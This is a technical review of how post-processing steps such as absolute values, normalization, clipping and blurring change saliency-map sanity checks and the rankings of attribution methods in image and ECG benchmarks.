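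For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the similarity measure. The rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, as did SSIM and HOG similarity, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps. Plain gradients passed the test because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation failed, since its maps stayed nearly the same throughout.

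According to the paper, Grad-CAM also passed, but its SSIM stayed about as high as Guided Backpropagation's. The paper measured SSIM only on signed maps, so its results don't show how much taking absolute values would have changed the SSIM.

A second test kept the training procedure but shuffled the labels, so the network could only memorize them. The signs of integrated gradients changed, but the shape of the digit or piece of clothing remained visible.

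### The reply of Sundararajan and Taly

The first version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), did not include the signed correlations. It reported that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note that the similarity came from two choices in the analysis. They examined only integrated gradients, on 50 handwritten digits.

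| Scores compared | Rank correlation after randomization |
| --- | --- |
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that aren't black | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0.0 |

The first choice was to include the black background. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network does. About 80% of a digit image is black, so the two maps agree on most pixels by construction. If two non-negative maps are zero at the same share p of pixels and unrelated elsewhere, their expected rank correlation is

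3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are shared zeros and 0.98 when 80% are. In a signed map the shared zeros do much less harm, because they fall in the middle of the ranking instead of at the bottom.

The second choice, taking absolute values, explains the remaining correlation of 0.4, together with the fact that integrated gradients multiply by the input. Both maps contain the same image as a factor, so a brighter pixel tends to get a larger absolute score in both. Sundararajan and Taly checked this by multiplying digits by pairs of random vectors. The absolute products had an average correlation of 0.424, about the same as the correlation between the maps of the trained and randomized networks. The networks' weights therefore contributed little or nothing to the similarity.

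In signed maps, parts of an "8" switched from positive to negative as the network was randomized. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, while the randomized networks' maps looked disjointed. Scaling each map separately also hid a drop in the total of its scores toward zero, which happened because the network's score for the original label fell.

The reply shows that the test didn't establish a fault in integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Taly say that their reply doesn't show the method is trustworthy. It also doesn't show that viewers would notice the changed signs.

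### How signs can change while the outline stays

One example is a small network whose input is a row of eight pixels. One detector measures how much the brightness rises from each pixel to the next, and another measures how much it falls. Both output zero when the difference is tiny. The output layer multiplies the total rise by *a* and the total fall by *b*, then adds the results.

In the trained network, a is 3 and b is 2. Randomizing the output layer changes them to −2 and 3 but leaves the detectors unchanged.

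| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | Dark | Dark | Bright | Bright | Bright | Dark | Dark | Dark |
| Trained gradient | 0 | −3 | +3 | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomized gradient | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | +3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, absolute | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomized, absolute | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation is 0 between the signed gradients and 0.78 between their absolute values. Both absolute maps outline the bright object. They show where the detectors respond but not whether a response raises or lowers the class score, which is what randomizing the output layer changed.

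Outlines can appear even if the detectors are random too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* analyzes a network with one random 3-by-3 filter, where the pixels beneath each unit switch it on or off. In a uniform area, neighboring units are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some units are on and others off, so the gradients differ from those in the surrounding area. The map therefore resembles the output of an edge detector.

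This happens to a plain gradient in a very shallow network. In the deep networks the paper tested, plain gradients changed enough to pass, and the persistent outlines came mostly from methods that multiply by the input.

### Signed maps can still be compared without their signs

HOG similarity stayed high for integrated gradients, even though the paper calculated it without taking absolute values, because the measure mostly ignores the signs that remain in the map. The scikit-image function the paper used treats a change from dark to light and a change from light to dark as the same direction. At the left edge of the eight-pixel example, the trained map goes from −3 to +3 and the randomized one from +2 to −2, and HOG counts these as the same kind of edge.

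SSIM has a different problem. It compares small patches A and B, using their means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by very small numbers. For maps that run from −1 to 1, the usual C₂ is 0.0036. Take two unrelated patches with means of zero, so that the first factor is 1 and the covariance is 0:

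| Standard deviation in each patch | SSIM |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.0036 / (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.0036) = 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.0036 / (0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.0036) = 0.82 |

The two rows could be the same patches. If an extreme pixel elsewhere in each map is ten times as large, normalizing by the maximum makes every other value ten times smaller, and two unrelated patches get an SSIM close to 1. This may partly explain why SSIM stayed high for signed integrated gradients.

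The paper checked its measures against random noise. The average similarity between integrated gradients and noise was below 0.005 on every measure. But the noise filled the whole picture, so this check doesn't show how similar two unrelated maps would be if both were nearly blank in the same places.

It is hard to tell from the literature which normalization was used. The original paper gives only the range, −1 to 1. Binder and colleagues say the maps were divided by their largest absolute value. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) says the normalization used the minimum and maximum, which can map zero to a nonzero value.

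### Noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2022. Methods score better on the test when their maps become less similar, even if the maps are only noise. They proved that, if negative covariance is ruled out, both SSIM and rank correlation are lowest when the two maps are uncorrelated. A method that ignored the network and drew random numbers each time would therefore do extremely well.

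Normalizing by the second moment, as Binder and colleagues recommend, doesn't solve this. After this step, the mean squared difference between two maps is

2 − 2 × (average product of their scores)

Identical maps score 0 and unrelated maps score about 2. In the ImageNet experiments, plain gradients and integrated gradients scored close to 2. The test can't show whether these maps respond strongly to the weights or are so noisy that any two would look unrelated.

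A good map might also change only partly because randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact. A pixel that doesn't affect the output of those layers can't affect the model's output, whatever weights the upper layers have. Areas with strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a neuron, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the weights are random and the stronger group's contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

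Some networks also have connections that skip layers. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so the map should have stayed similar. They conclude that the test can show whether randomization has any effect on a map, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. They add that the mismatch between the test and what a good map should do is especially strong with absolute scores.

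### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström and colleagues built on a 2023 workshop paper and tried two changes. Both used SSIM or a replacement for it, on ImageNet and two sets of small images.

The first change averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, to remove noise from the map. This raised the SSIM of gradient methods, as expected if noise had helped them. The SSIM of Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so by this measure noise explains only a small part of the gap.

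The order of randomization also mattered. Randomizing one layer at either end of the network reduced accuracy to chance, about 0.1%. But when randomization started near the input, the maps changed faster and the methods differed less from one another. Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost independent of the weights, responded to them under this order. Its failure in the original test was therefore partly due to the trained layers that the test had left in place.

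The second change replaces the pixel-by-pixel comparison of two maps with a comparison of their entropy. The test sorts each map's scores into 100 bins, calculates the entropy (how evenly the scores fill the bins), and measures how much it rises when the whole network is randomized. Multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect, and the scores keep their signs. Guided Backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad in this version, the reverse of the 2018 result.

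Clipping could still affect this measure if the bins are equally wide and span the full range. A thousand scores spread evenly over 100 bins have an entropy of 4.6. Adding one score 100 times as large as the largest of them pushes all the others into one bin, and the entropy drops to about 0.01.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the three tests, with a maximum of 1 for staying stable under small disturbances and reacting to large ones. Across 16 combinations of model, dataset and methods, the original test scored 0.52 to 0.69, the noise-averaging version 0.53 to 0.69 and the entropy version 0.55 to 0.74. The original test never scored highest, but many of the differences were within the margin of error, so none of the tests is a firm basis for ranking methods.

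Their processing also differed between methods. They took absolute values for SmoothGrad and for the gradient version they call "Saliency", kept only positive scores for Grad-CAM, and left the signs unchanged for the other methods. They included the signed gradient as a separate method, so their experiments directly test the effect of taking absolute values, but they mostly discuss the gradient methods as a group.

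*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients on an Inception network fell close to zero once the last layer's weights were randomized. It also cautions that results depend on how the random weights are drawn.

Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier called HiT and reports "absolute rank correlation" and absolute Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores and not just their order. The maps looked more similar by Pearson correlation. "Absolute" could mean taking the absolute value of the scores or of the correlation itself. In the eight-pixel example, using absolute scores gives 0.78, while taking the absolute value of the correlation gives 0. The paper concludes from the low similarity that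 the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but low similarity is not enough to show this, because random noise would also have low similarity.

### Absolute values inside the network

The processing described so far happens after the attribution method has run, but some methods remove signs earlier, when they merge the channels of hidden layers. In 2020, *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* tested whether the resulting maps still depend on the class they are supposed to explain.

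Suppose two hidden channels respond to a cat in a photograph, one to fur and one to pointed ears, each with an activation of 1. The fur channel has a weight of +1 for both "cat" and "dog". The ear channel has a weight of +3 for "cat" and −3 for "dog".

| Processing at the cat | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum, then drop negative totals (Grad-CAM) | 4 | 0 |
| Drop negative values, then sum | 4 | 1 |
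| Absolute values, then sum | 4 | 4 |

Dropping negative values first, as Grad-CAM++ does with its gradients, leaves some of the cat in the map for "dog". Taking absolute values first, as FullGrad does, makes the cat equally bright in both maps.

The study used the VGG-16 network and photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. It compared the map for the highest-scoring class with the map for the lowest-scoring class, using the rank correlation between their HOG summaries. A correlation near 1 means the maps barely depend on the class.

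It also ran two versions of the Pointing Game on photographs with several kinds of object. The ordinary version uses the map for each object's own class. The restricted version uses the top class's map for every object, so a method that responds to the class should do worse on it.

| Method | Correlation between classes | Pointing Game | Restricted version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1% | 48.9% |
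| Grad-CAM, absolute values first | 0.69 | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 66.2% | 54.1% |
| FullGrad | 0.48 | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Hidden-layer gradients, without activations | 0.29 | 63.9% | 56.3% |
| Plain input gradient | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |

The first two rows are the best evidence because they use the same network, layer and measure and differ only in the order of operations. Taking absolute values first raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.69 and nearly closed the gap between the two games. In earlier layers, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.99 when absolute values were used. Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad differ from Grad-CAM in other ways too, so their figures don't isolate the effect of the sign.

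The result applies only partly to plain input gradients. Grad-CAM multiplies its weights by activations, which are the same for every class. Once the signs are removed, this shared factor can dominate the map, much as the image did in the maps of digits. When the study merged hidden-layer gradients without activations, the correlation in earlier layers was only 0.32 to 0.43. Gradient times input and integrated gradients also have a shared factor, the image, so they are probably more prone to this problem than the plain gradient.

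The plain gradient's figure of 0.44 is hard to interpret. If the HOG function ignored the direction of brightness changes, as the one in the 2018 paper did, it would treat two maps with opposite signs as identical, and part of the 0.44 could come from the measure. The study notes that plain gradients looked similar across classes in many images, and that other researchers had reached contradictory conclusions about this.

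### Finding the cause of a failed test

A map that changes little after randomization can reflect a fault in the attribution method, the post-processing or the measure. It can also be correct, if the network's behavior has hardly changed. To separate these explanations, one could save the raw signed scores and compare them before and after each processing step.

| Comparison | What a high similarity would suggest |
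| --- | --- |
| The two networks' class scores, over many images | The networks still behave alike, so their maps should too |
| Raw signed scores, leaving out pixels that must be zero | The attribution method preserves something besides the learned weights |
| Processed maps, when the raw scores are unrelated | Processing creates the similarity |
| Two sets of random scores with the same processing | The measure finds similarity where there is none |

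For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the random scores in the last row should first be multiplied by the image. Sundararajan and Taly did this, and their reference value of 0.424 accounts for the 0.4 that remained after randomization. A useful test would include this reference value for every method, measure and type of processing. It would also include the similarity between maps from slightly noisy copies of the same image in the unrandomized network. If even those maps look unrelated, a large change after randomization is weak evidence that the maps depend on the weights.

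Photographs with one obvious object make the cause harder to find, because a trained network and an edge detector may both highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the shape. A good map should highlight a different object for each network, even though the image and its edges are the same, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed this test.

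This is consistent with Guided Backpropagation's correlation of 0.99 between maps for different classes. Its maps can differ between networks that have learned different features and still be almost identical for two classes in the same network. Maps therefore need separate tests for dependence on the model and on the class, both using the same processing that readers will see.

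## Can processing decide which attribution method wins a comparison?

Researchers usually compare attribution methods by their average scores over many images or texts. Post-processing can change which method wins, but only through steps that affect those scores.

### Which steps affect which metrics

Most metrics use one of the following:

- The order of the scores, as in deletion and retraining tests, rank accuracy and the Pointing Game.
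- The share of a map's total that lies inside a mask, as in mass accuracy.
- The match between the scores and changes in the model's output. Some tests, like Ancona and colleagues', correlate the total score of a group of pixels with the effect of removing it. Others measure how far apart the two are.

The table shows whether each processing step can change the result, and why.

| Step | Order of scores | Share inside a mask | Match with output changes |
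| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divide by a positive number (max-abs, L1, L2) | No, the order stays the same | No, the divisor cancels out | Only if the metric compares sizes or pools several images |
| Subtract a constant (part of min-max and z-score) | No, the order stays the same | Yes, every pixel's score changes by the same amount | Yes, except for a correlation over groups of equal size |
| Square non-negative scores | No, the order stays the same | Yes, strong pixels gain share | Yes, strong pixels get too much weight |
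| Clip the highest scores | Only by creating ties at the top | Yes, strong pixels lose share | Yes, strong pixels get too little weight |
| Take absolute values | Yes, strongly negative scores move to the top | Yes, negative scores now add to the total | Yes, scores against the class now count for it |
| Drop negative scores | Only by creating ties at the bottom | Yes, negative scores leave the total | Yes, scores against the class now count as zero |
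| Merge channels | Yes, opposite signs may cancel | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, unless the rule is a signed sum |
| Blur | Yes, neighbors affect each pixel | Yes, scores leak across the mask's edge | Yes, scores move to other pixels |

The first column relies on a simple fact: a strictly increasing function never changes which of two scores is higher. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) states this as a lemma, to explain why two attribution methods for text ranked three language models in the same order while giving them different scores. The lemma covers the order of the inputs within one explanation. It extends to the order of models or methods only if the metric ignores the size of the scores. Mass accuracy doesn't, as these two invented maps of four pixels show:

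| Map | Scores on the object | Scores on the background | Mass accuracy | After squaring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Squaring reverses the winner, although the pixels keep their order in both maps.

Adding a constant c to every pixel has a more predictable effect. If the mask holds m of the image's n pixels, and the map has a total of T, of which M is inside the mask, mass accuracy changes from M/T to

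(M + mc) / (T + nc)

As c grows, this score approaches m/n, the score of a uniform map. Min-max normalization of a signed map can therefore give a good method and a bad one nearly the same score.

Ties matter most in the Pointing Game. Clipping a 224 by 224 map at the 99th percentile leaves about 500 pixels tied for brightest. Software that takes the first maximum it finds will then choose the one closest to the top of the image.

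The type of metric can also affect how large a lead looks. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a variant of integrated gradients that uses squared gradients to weight each input. They report an average lead of only 0.44% on three tests that use the order of the pixels, but about 24% on localization. They say this is consistent with the order-based tests not detecting differences in score size. A method that mostly changes score sizes could therefore tie on order-based tests but win on localization.

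### FullGrad with and without signs

In results Srinivas and Fleuret published in 2019, their method, FullGrad, came first or last depending on how it handled signs. FullGrad adds gradient times input to maps from the network's inner layers. On handwritten digits, they compared a version that takes the absolute values of each map before adding the maps together with a version that keeps the signs.

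The first task, digit flipping, erases pixels from an "8" to make the network classify it as a "3". The score is the change in log-odds between the two digits, and higher is better. The second task, pixel perturbation, blackens the lowest-ranked pixels and measures the fractional change in the output. These pixels should be unimportant, so lower is better.

| Method | Digit flipping | 50% blackened | 70% blackened | 90% blackened |
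| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FullGrad, absolute values | 8.26 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad, signs kept | 12.93 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.44 |
| Random | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.12 |

FullGrad did best on digit flipping when it kept signs, but worse than every method except random erasure when it used absolute values. On pixel perturbation, the version with absolute values did better at every level.

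Digit flipping needs signed scores because it should first erase the pixels that count for "8" and against "3". Suppose a pixel on the left side of the "8" has a score of +2 for "8" and −2 for "3", while a pixel on the right side, which both digits share, has scores of +3 and +2. Subtracting the "3" score from the "8" score gives 4 for the left pixel and 1 for the right, so the left pixel is erased first. With absolute values, the differences are 0 and 1, so the right pixel is erased first, even though it is part of the "3".

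Signed maps cause a problem in pixel perturbation because their lowest-ranked pixels are those that count most strongly against the class, so blackening them can change the output a lot. Taking absolute values moves these pixels up the ranking and leaves the pixels with little influence at the bottom.

The comparison between the two versions of FullGrad is more informative than the comparison with other methods. All four methods scored between 18 and 21 on digit flipping, so a lead of 1 over the plain gradient is weak evidence. The table also shows how signs were handled only for FullGrad. Integrated gradients probably used absolute values for pixel perturbation, since a signed ranking would have blackened inked pixels with negative scores first, and the output would have been unlikely to stay exactly the same. The method's perfect score also depends on the dataset, because the black background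 has scores of zero and the test therefore begins by blackening pixels that are already black.

On photographs, FullGrad normally takes absolute values and rescales each map. Dropping both steps worsened the results on pixel perturbation with ImageNet and on retraining with CIFAR-100, though Srinivas and Fleuret give no figures for this. Dropping only the rescaling had no consistent effect, improving pixel perturbation results on the digits but not on the photographs.

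### Three treatments of heart recordings

*Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* tested sign handling and normalization in 2026 on two networks that separate normal from abnormal heart recordings. One network takes the standard twelve-lead signal as input, and the other takes CineECG, which reconstructs the path of the electrical impulse through the heart in three dimensions. The dataset had 8,000 recordings, half of them normal, and the networks were 83% and 79% accurate.

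For 20 additional cases, two experts marked the time segments they considered important, without seeing the original diagnosis or the networks' predictions. The study compared these marks with explanations from three sources:

- scores from the twelve-lead network, compared with marks on the twelve-lead signal
- scores from the CineECG network, compared with marks on the reconstruction
- "mapped" scores, which add up the twelve-lead network's signed scores at each moment and transfer the sum to the reconstruction

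The study set the signs so that positive scores supported the case's actual diagnosis. It then either kept only the positive scores, took absolute values, or applied min-max normalization to the signed scores. The table gives the overlap with the experts' marks (shared area divided by combined area) and the rank correlation, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Source | Processing | Overlap | Rank correlation |
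| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve-lead | Absolute | 0.32 (0.29 to 0.37) | 0.18 (0.11 to 0.23) |
| Twelve-lead | Positive only | 0.28 (0.26 to 0.34) | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) |
| Twelve-lead | Min-max | 0.28 (0.26 to 0.35) | 0.04 (0.03 to 0.06) |
| CineECG | Absolute | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.41) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.12) |
| CineECG | Positive only | 0.32 (0.27 to 0.39) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.07) |
| CineECG | Min-max | 0.34 (0.29 to 0.41) | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.08) |
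| Mapped | Absolute | 0.36 (0.32 to 0.44) | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.08) |
| Mapped | Positive only | 0.37 (0.32 to 0.44) | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.25) |
| Mapped | Min-max | 0.40 (0.35 to 0.47) | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.29) |

Absolute values did best for the twelve-lead signal and worst for the mapped scores. For the mapped scores, the interval around their rank correlation of −0.07 includes zero, so the data don't show that they made the ranking worse than an unrelated one. But the whole interval lies below the one for min-max normalization, which has a correlation of 0.22. Min-max normalization preserves the order, so the signed scores had the same correlation before any processing. Absolute values therefore removed a modest but real agreement with the experts. The overlap scores differ much less, and their intervals share most of their range.

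The order of operations may explain why the two sources need different processing. In a single lead, positive and negative scores can alternate within one relevant wave, so absolute values may help show the whole wave. The mapped scores are already signed sums over twelve leads. A moment with a negative sum counts against the diagnosis overall, and taking the absolute value makes it look like evidence for the diagnosis.

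In the study, processing also changed which attribution method best matched the experts. The comparison included integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over randomly chosen baselines, and two methods that don't use gradients. For the twelve-lead signal, integrated gradients did best with absolute values, but Gradient SHAP did best with either of the other treatments. For the CineECG network, Gradient SHAP ranked first only with min-max normalization. For the mapped scores, integrated gradients ranked first with all three treatments.

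A small change in score could easily change which method ranks first, since the two leading methods had twelve-lead rank correlations of 0.18 and 0.17 with the best processing for each. Changes in the top method also make the table's rows harder to compare, because each row uses the winning method for that treatment. Only the three mapped rows compare treatments of the same method throughout.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well. The study chose the attribution method and threshold for each row by how well they matched the experts on the same 20 cases. Resampling those cases afterward shows how much the chosen combination's agreement with the experts varies, but not how much chance inflated that agreement during selection.

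A better match with experts also may not mean a better explanation of the network. With the best settings, the mapped scores matched the experts' marks more closely when the network's answer differed from the diagnosis than when the two agreed. The study suggests that the network finds the right features even when its final decision is wrong. But a positive score meant evidence for the actual diagnosis, which in those cases was not the network's answer.

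### One protocol for all methods

Using the same processing for every method may not make a comparison fair, because the same step can affect methods differently, as the earlier comparison of integrated gradients and Grad-CAM showed. *Does Explainability Transfer?* uses a shared protocol of absolute values and min-max normalization. Such a protocol is still easy to repeat and leaves researchers little room to favor one method.

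This invented example compares three maps for "cat" in a photograph that also contains a dog. The last two columns give mass accuracy when the mask covers the cat.

| Method | Cat | Dog | Background | Absolute values | Positive scores only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed contributions | +6 | −4 | +1 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Method with only positive scores | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Input gradient, dark cat | −6 | +1 | +1 | 0.75 | 0 |

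Taking absolute values makes the dog's evidence against "cat" count as evidence for "cat" outside the mask, so the signed contributions drop to last place. The method with only positive scores is unaffected. Dropping negative scores helps the signed contributions but erases the dark cat from the gradient map, as it would erase the dark ball in the earlier example. The two protocols produce opposite rankings, even though each treats all three maps identically.

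A shared protocol can also preserve differences in how methods score pixels. The benchmark includes both SmoothGrad and VarGrad. VarGrad's scores are variances, so a pixel whose gradients fluctuate twice as much gets four times the score. Absolute values and min-max normalization don't undo this squaring.

| Network | SmoothGrad: share inside the object | VarGrad: share inside the object | SmoothGrad: Pointing Game | VarGrad: Pointing Game |
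| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

VarGrad matched or beat SmoothGrad on the share inside the object for all eight networks, but it led in the Pointing Game only on ResNet-50. Squaring probably explains part of this, because it raises the share of the strongest pixels but doesn't change which pixel is brightest. The metrics also use different targets, since the Pointing Game uses a box around the object and the share is measured within its exact outline. Taking the square root of VarGrad's scores would separate the two explanations without changing the order of the pixels.

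One of the benchmark's conclusions is that Grad-CAM's lead in the Pointing Game comes largely from that metric. The evidence given is that VarGrad ties with or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks when methods are compared by share inside the object. One of those ties is on ResNet-50, where both methods score 0.58, and VarGrad would probably fall behind there if its scores were not squared.

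The benchmark also measures faithfulness correlation, which compares scores with output changes, but the methods differed little on this metric. Min-max normalization can't be the reason, because the test removes values in groups of 224, and when groups are the same size, shifting and scaling the scores doesn't change the correlation. Absolute values might contribute, since a sum of non-negative scores doesn't show whether a group supports the class or counts against it.

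### Separate processing for each method

The alternative is to give each method the processing that suits it. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested which methods need absolute values. They added a trigger pattern, such as a faint watermark, to some of the classifiers' training images and changed those images' labels. The classifiers learned to give the wrong label whenever the trigger was present, so the trigger's pixels serve as the ground truth for attribution.

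Yang and colleagues tested each map by replacing the highest-ranked pixels, as many as the trigger contained, with pixels from the clean image. They measured how often the classifier still gave the wrong label and how much of the trigger the top pixels covered. Both measures use only the order of the scores, so differences in scale can't affect them.

Nine methods went through the test with and without absolute values, on small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and ImageNet:

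- The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM did better with absolute values on all three datasets.
- Grad-CAM hardly changed, even though Yang and colleagues had removed the step that normally sets its negative scores to zero.
- FullGrad's results varied between datasets.
- Integrated gradients and similar methods benefited less from absolute values on datasets with darker images.

The first result fits the dark-ball example. A trigger pixel matters whether it needs to be brighter or darker, so the size of its gradient is a better guide to its importance than the sign. Yang and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients fluctuate less when an image is close to the black baseline, which would explain the last result.

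They then fixed the settings for the final comparison. One of these, which they had tested in the same way, was whether a method explains the class score or the probability calculated from it.

| Family | Sign | Output explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient methods | Absolute values | Class score |
| Integration methods | Kept | Class score |
| Grad-CAM and FullGrad | Kept | Probability |

With these settings, gradient and integration methods generally beat Grad-CAM and FullGrad. Gradient methods did best on the small photographs and integration methods on the traffic signs. Yang and colleagues had chosen the settings using the same benchmark and datasets they then used to rank the methods. Performance didn't determine every setting, because they kept the plus and minus signs of the integration methods' scores so that the scores would still add up to the difference in the model's output.

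Using separate processing for each method has the same benefit and drawback as CLEVR-XAI's choice of channel rules. No method loses because of an unsuitable rule, but the benchmark ranks combinations of method and processing rather than methods alone.

Trying more processing rules also makes a method's best score more likely to be inflated by chance. Suppose a method has ten equally good rules, and random error shifts each measured result by about 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will look about 0.03 better than it is, while a method with only one rule gets no such advantage. The effect is negligible with tens of thousands of test questions but can matter with 20 heart recordings. Choosing the rules on separate images removes this advantage, but a rule can still exploit the metric, as squaring or a high threshold can with mass accuracy.

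### How much disagreement comes from processing?

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods that found median rank correlations below 0.5. It argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods share settings such as the baseline, and recommends first checking that they explain the same output and score the same units. For images, the second check involves post-processing, because one method may score color channels and another whole regions.

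The clearest measurement of processing's contribution comes from Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They placed four photographs of different classes in a 2-by-2 grid and checked how well a map for one class picked out the right photograph:

localization score = positive scores in the right photograph / positive scores in the whole grid

A uniform map would get a localization score of 0.25. On the VGG11 network, integrated gradients scored poorly and Grad-CAM scored well. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores across grids was only 0.34, but it rose to 0.80 after Rao and colleagues blurred the integrated-gradients maps. The strongest blur alone was enough to put integrated gradients ahead of Grad-CAM.

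That blur was very wide, with a standard deviation of about 64 pixels in an image of 448 by 448. It works because opposite signs cancel before the score drops the negative values. Here are four invented pixels from the right photograph and four from a wrong one:

| Processing | Right photograph | Wrong photograph | Localization score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +5, −3, +4, −2 | +4, −5, +3, −4 | 9 / 16 = 0.56 |
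| Average within each photograph | +1 each | −0.5 each | 4 / 4 = 1 |
| Absolute values, then average | 3.5 each | 4 each | 14 / 30 = 0.47 |

Averaging shows that the first photograph supports the class overall and the second counts against it. Taking absolute values first removes that information, and blurring afterward can't restore it. Siegel and colleagues blurred their brain maps only after taking absolute values, so the blur could smooth the maps but couldn't separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it.

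Blurring improved integrated gradients on both VGG11 and ResNet18, but it improved gradient times input on VGG11 and not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalization was the cause, because it centers values inside the network around zero, which can scramble the signs of contributions. When they tested a VGG11 with batch normalization, blurring no longer gave a consistent improvement. Whether blurring changes the winner therefore depends on both the method and the network.

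The correlation of 0.80 means that the two methods tended to score well or badly on the same grids, though they may have highlighted different pixels. Part of the original gap also arose because integrated gradients normally explain the whole network, while Grad-CAM explains only its last part. When Rao and colleagues applied both methods to the last convolutional layer, the methods performed about equally well without any blurring.

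Other studies point to causes outside post-processing. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traced most of the disagreement in its simulations to different baselines. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that rankings on insertion and deletion tests depend strongly on what replaces the removed pixels. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight methods on six network architectures and four datasets and found that their rankings changed with the evaluation settings. None of these results isolates the effect of processing, so it would be a mistake to blame processing for every conflict between benchmarks.

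A researcher could also choose the settings deliberately. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treat this as an attack on the evaluation. The attacker looks through settings that other researchers would accept and picks the one that maximizes

score of the favored method − sum of the other methods' scores

A small change to the test can change which method wins. In this comparison of three methods on handwritten digits, the two tests differ only in whether they replace pixels with random noise or blur them. Lower scores are better.

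| Method | Random noise | Blurring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP goes from last to first. As a defense, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods across many settings instead of one.

They list normalization among the settings a researcher can choose, but this example changes only how the test alters the image. On a deletion test, taking absolute values would suit this attack better than normalization, because it changes the order of the pixels and a paper can describe it as a standard step.
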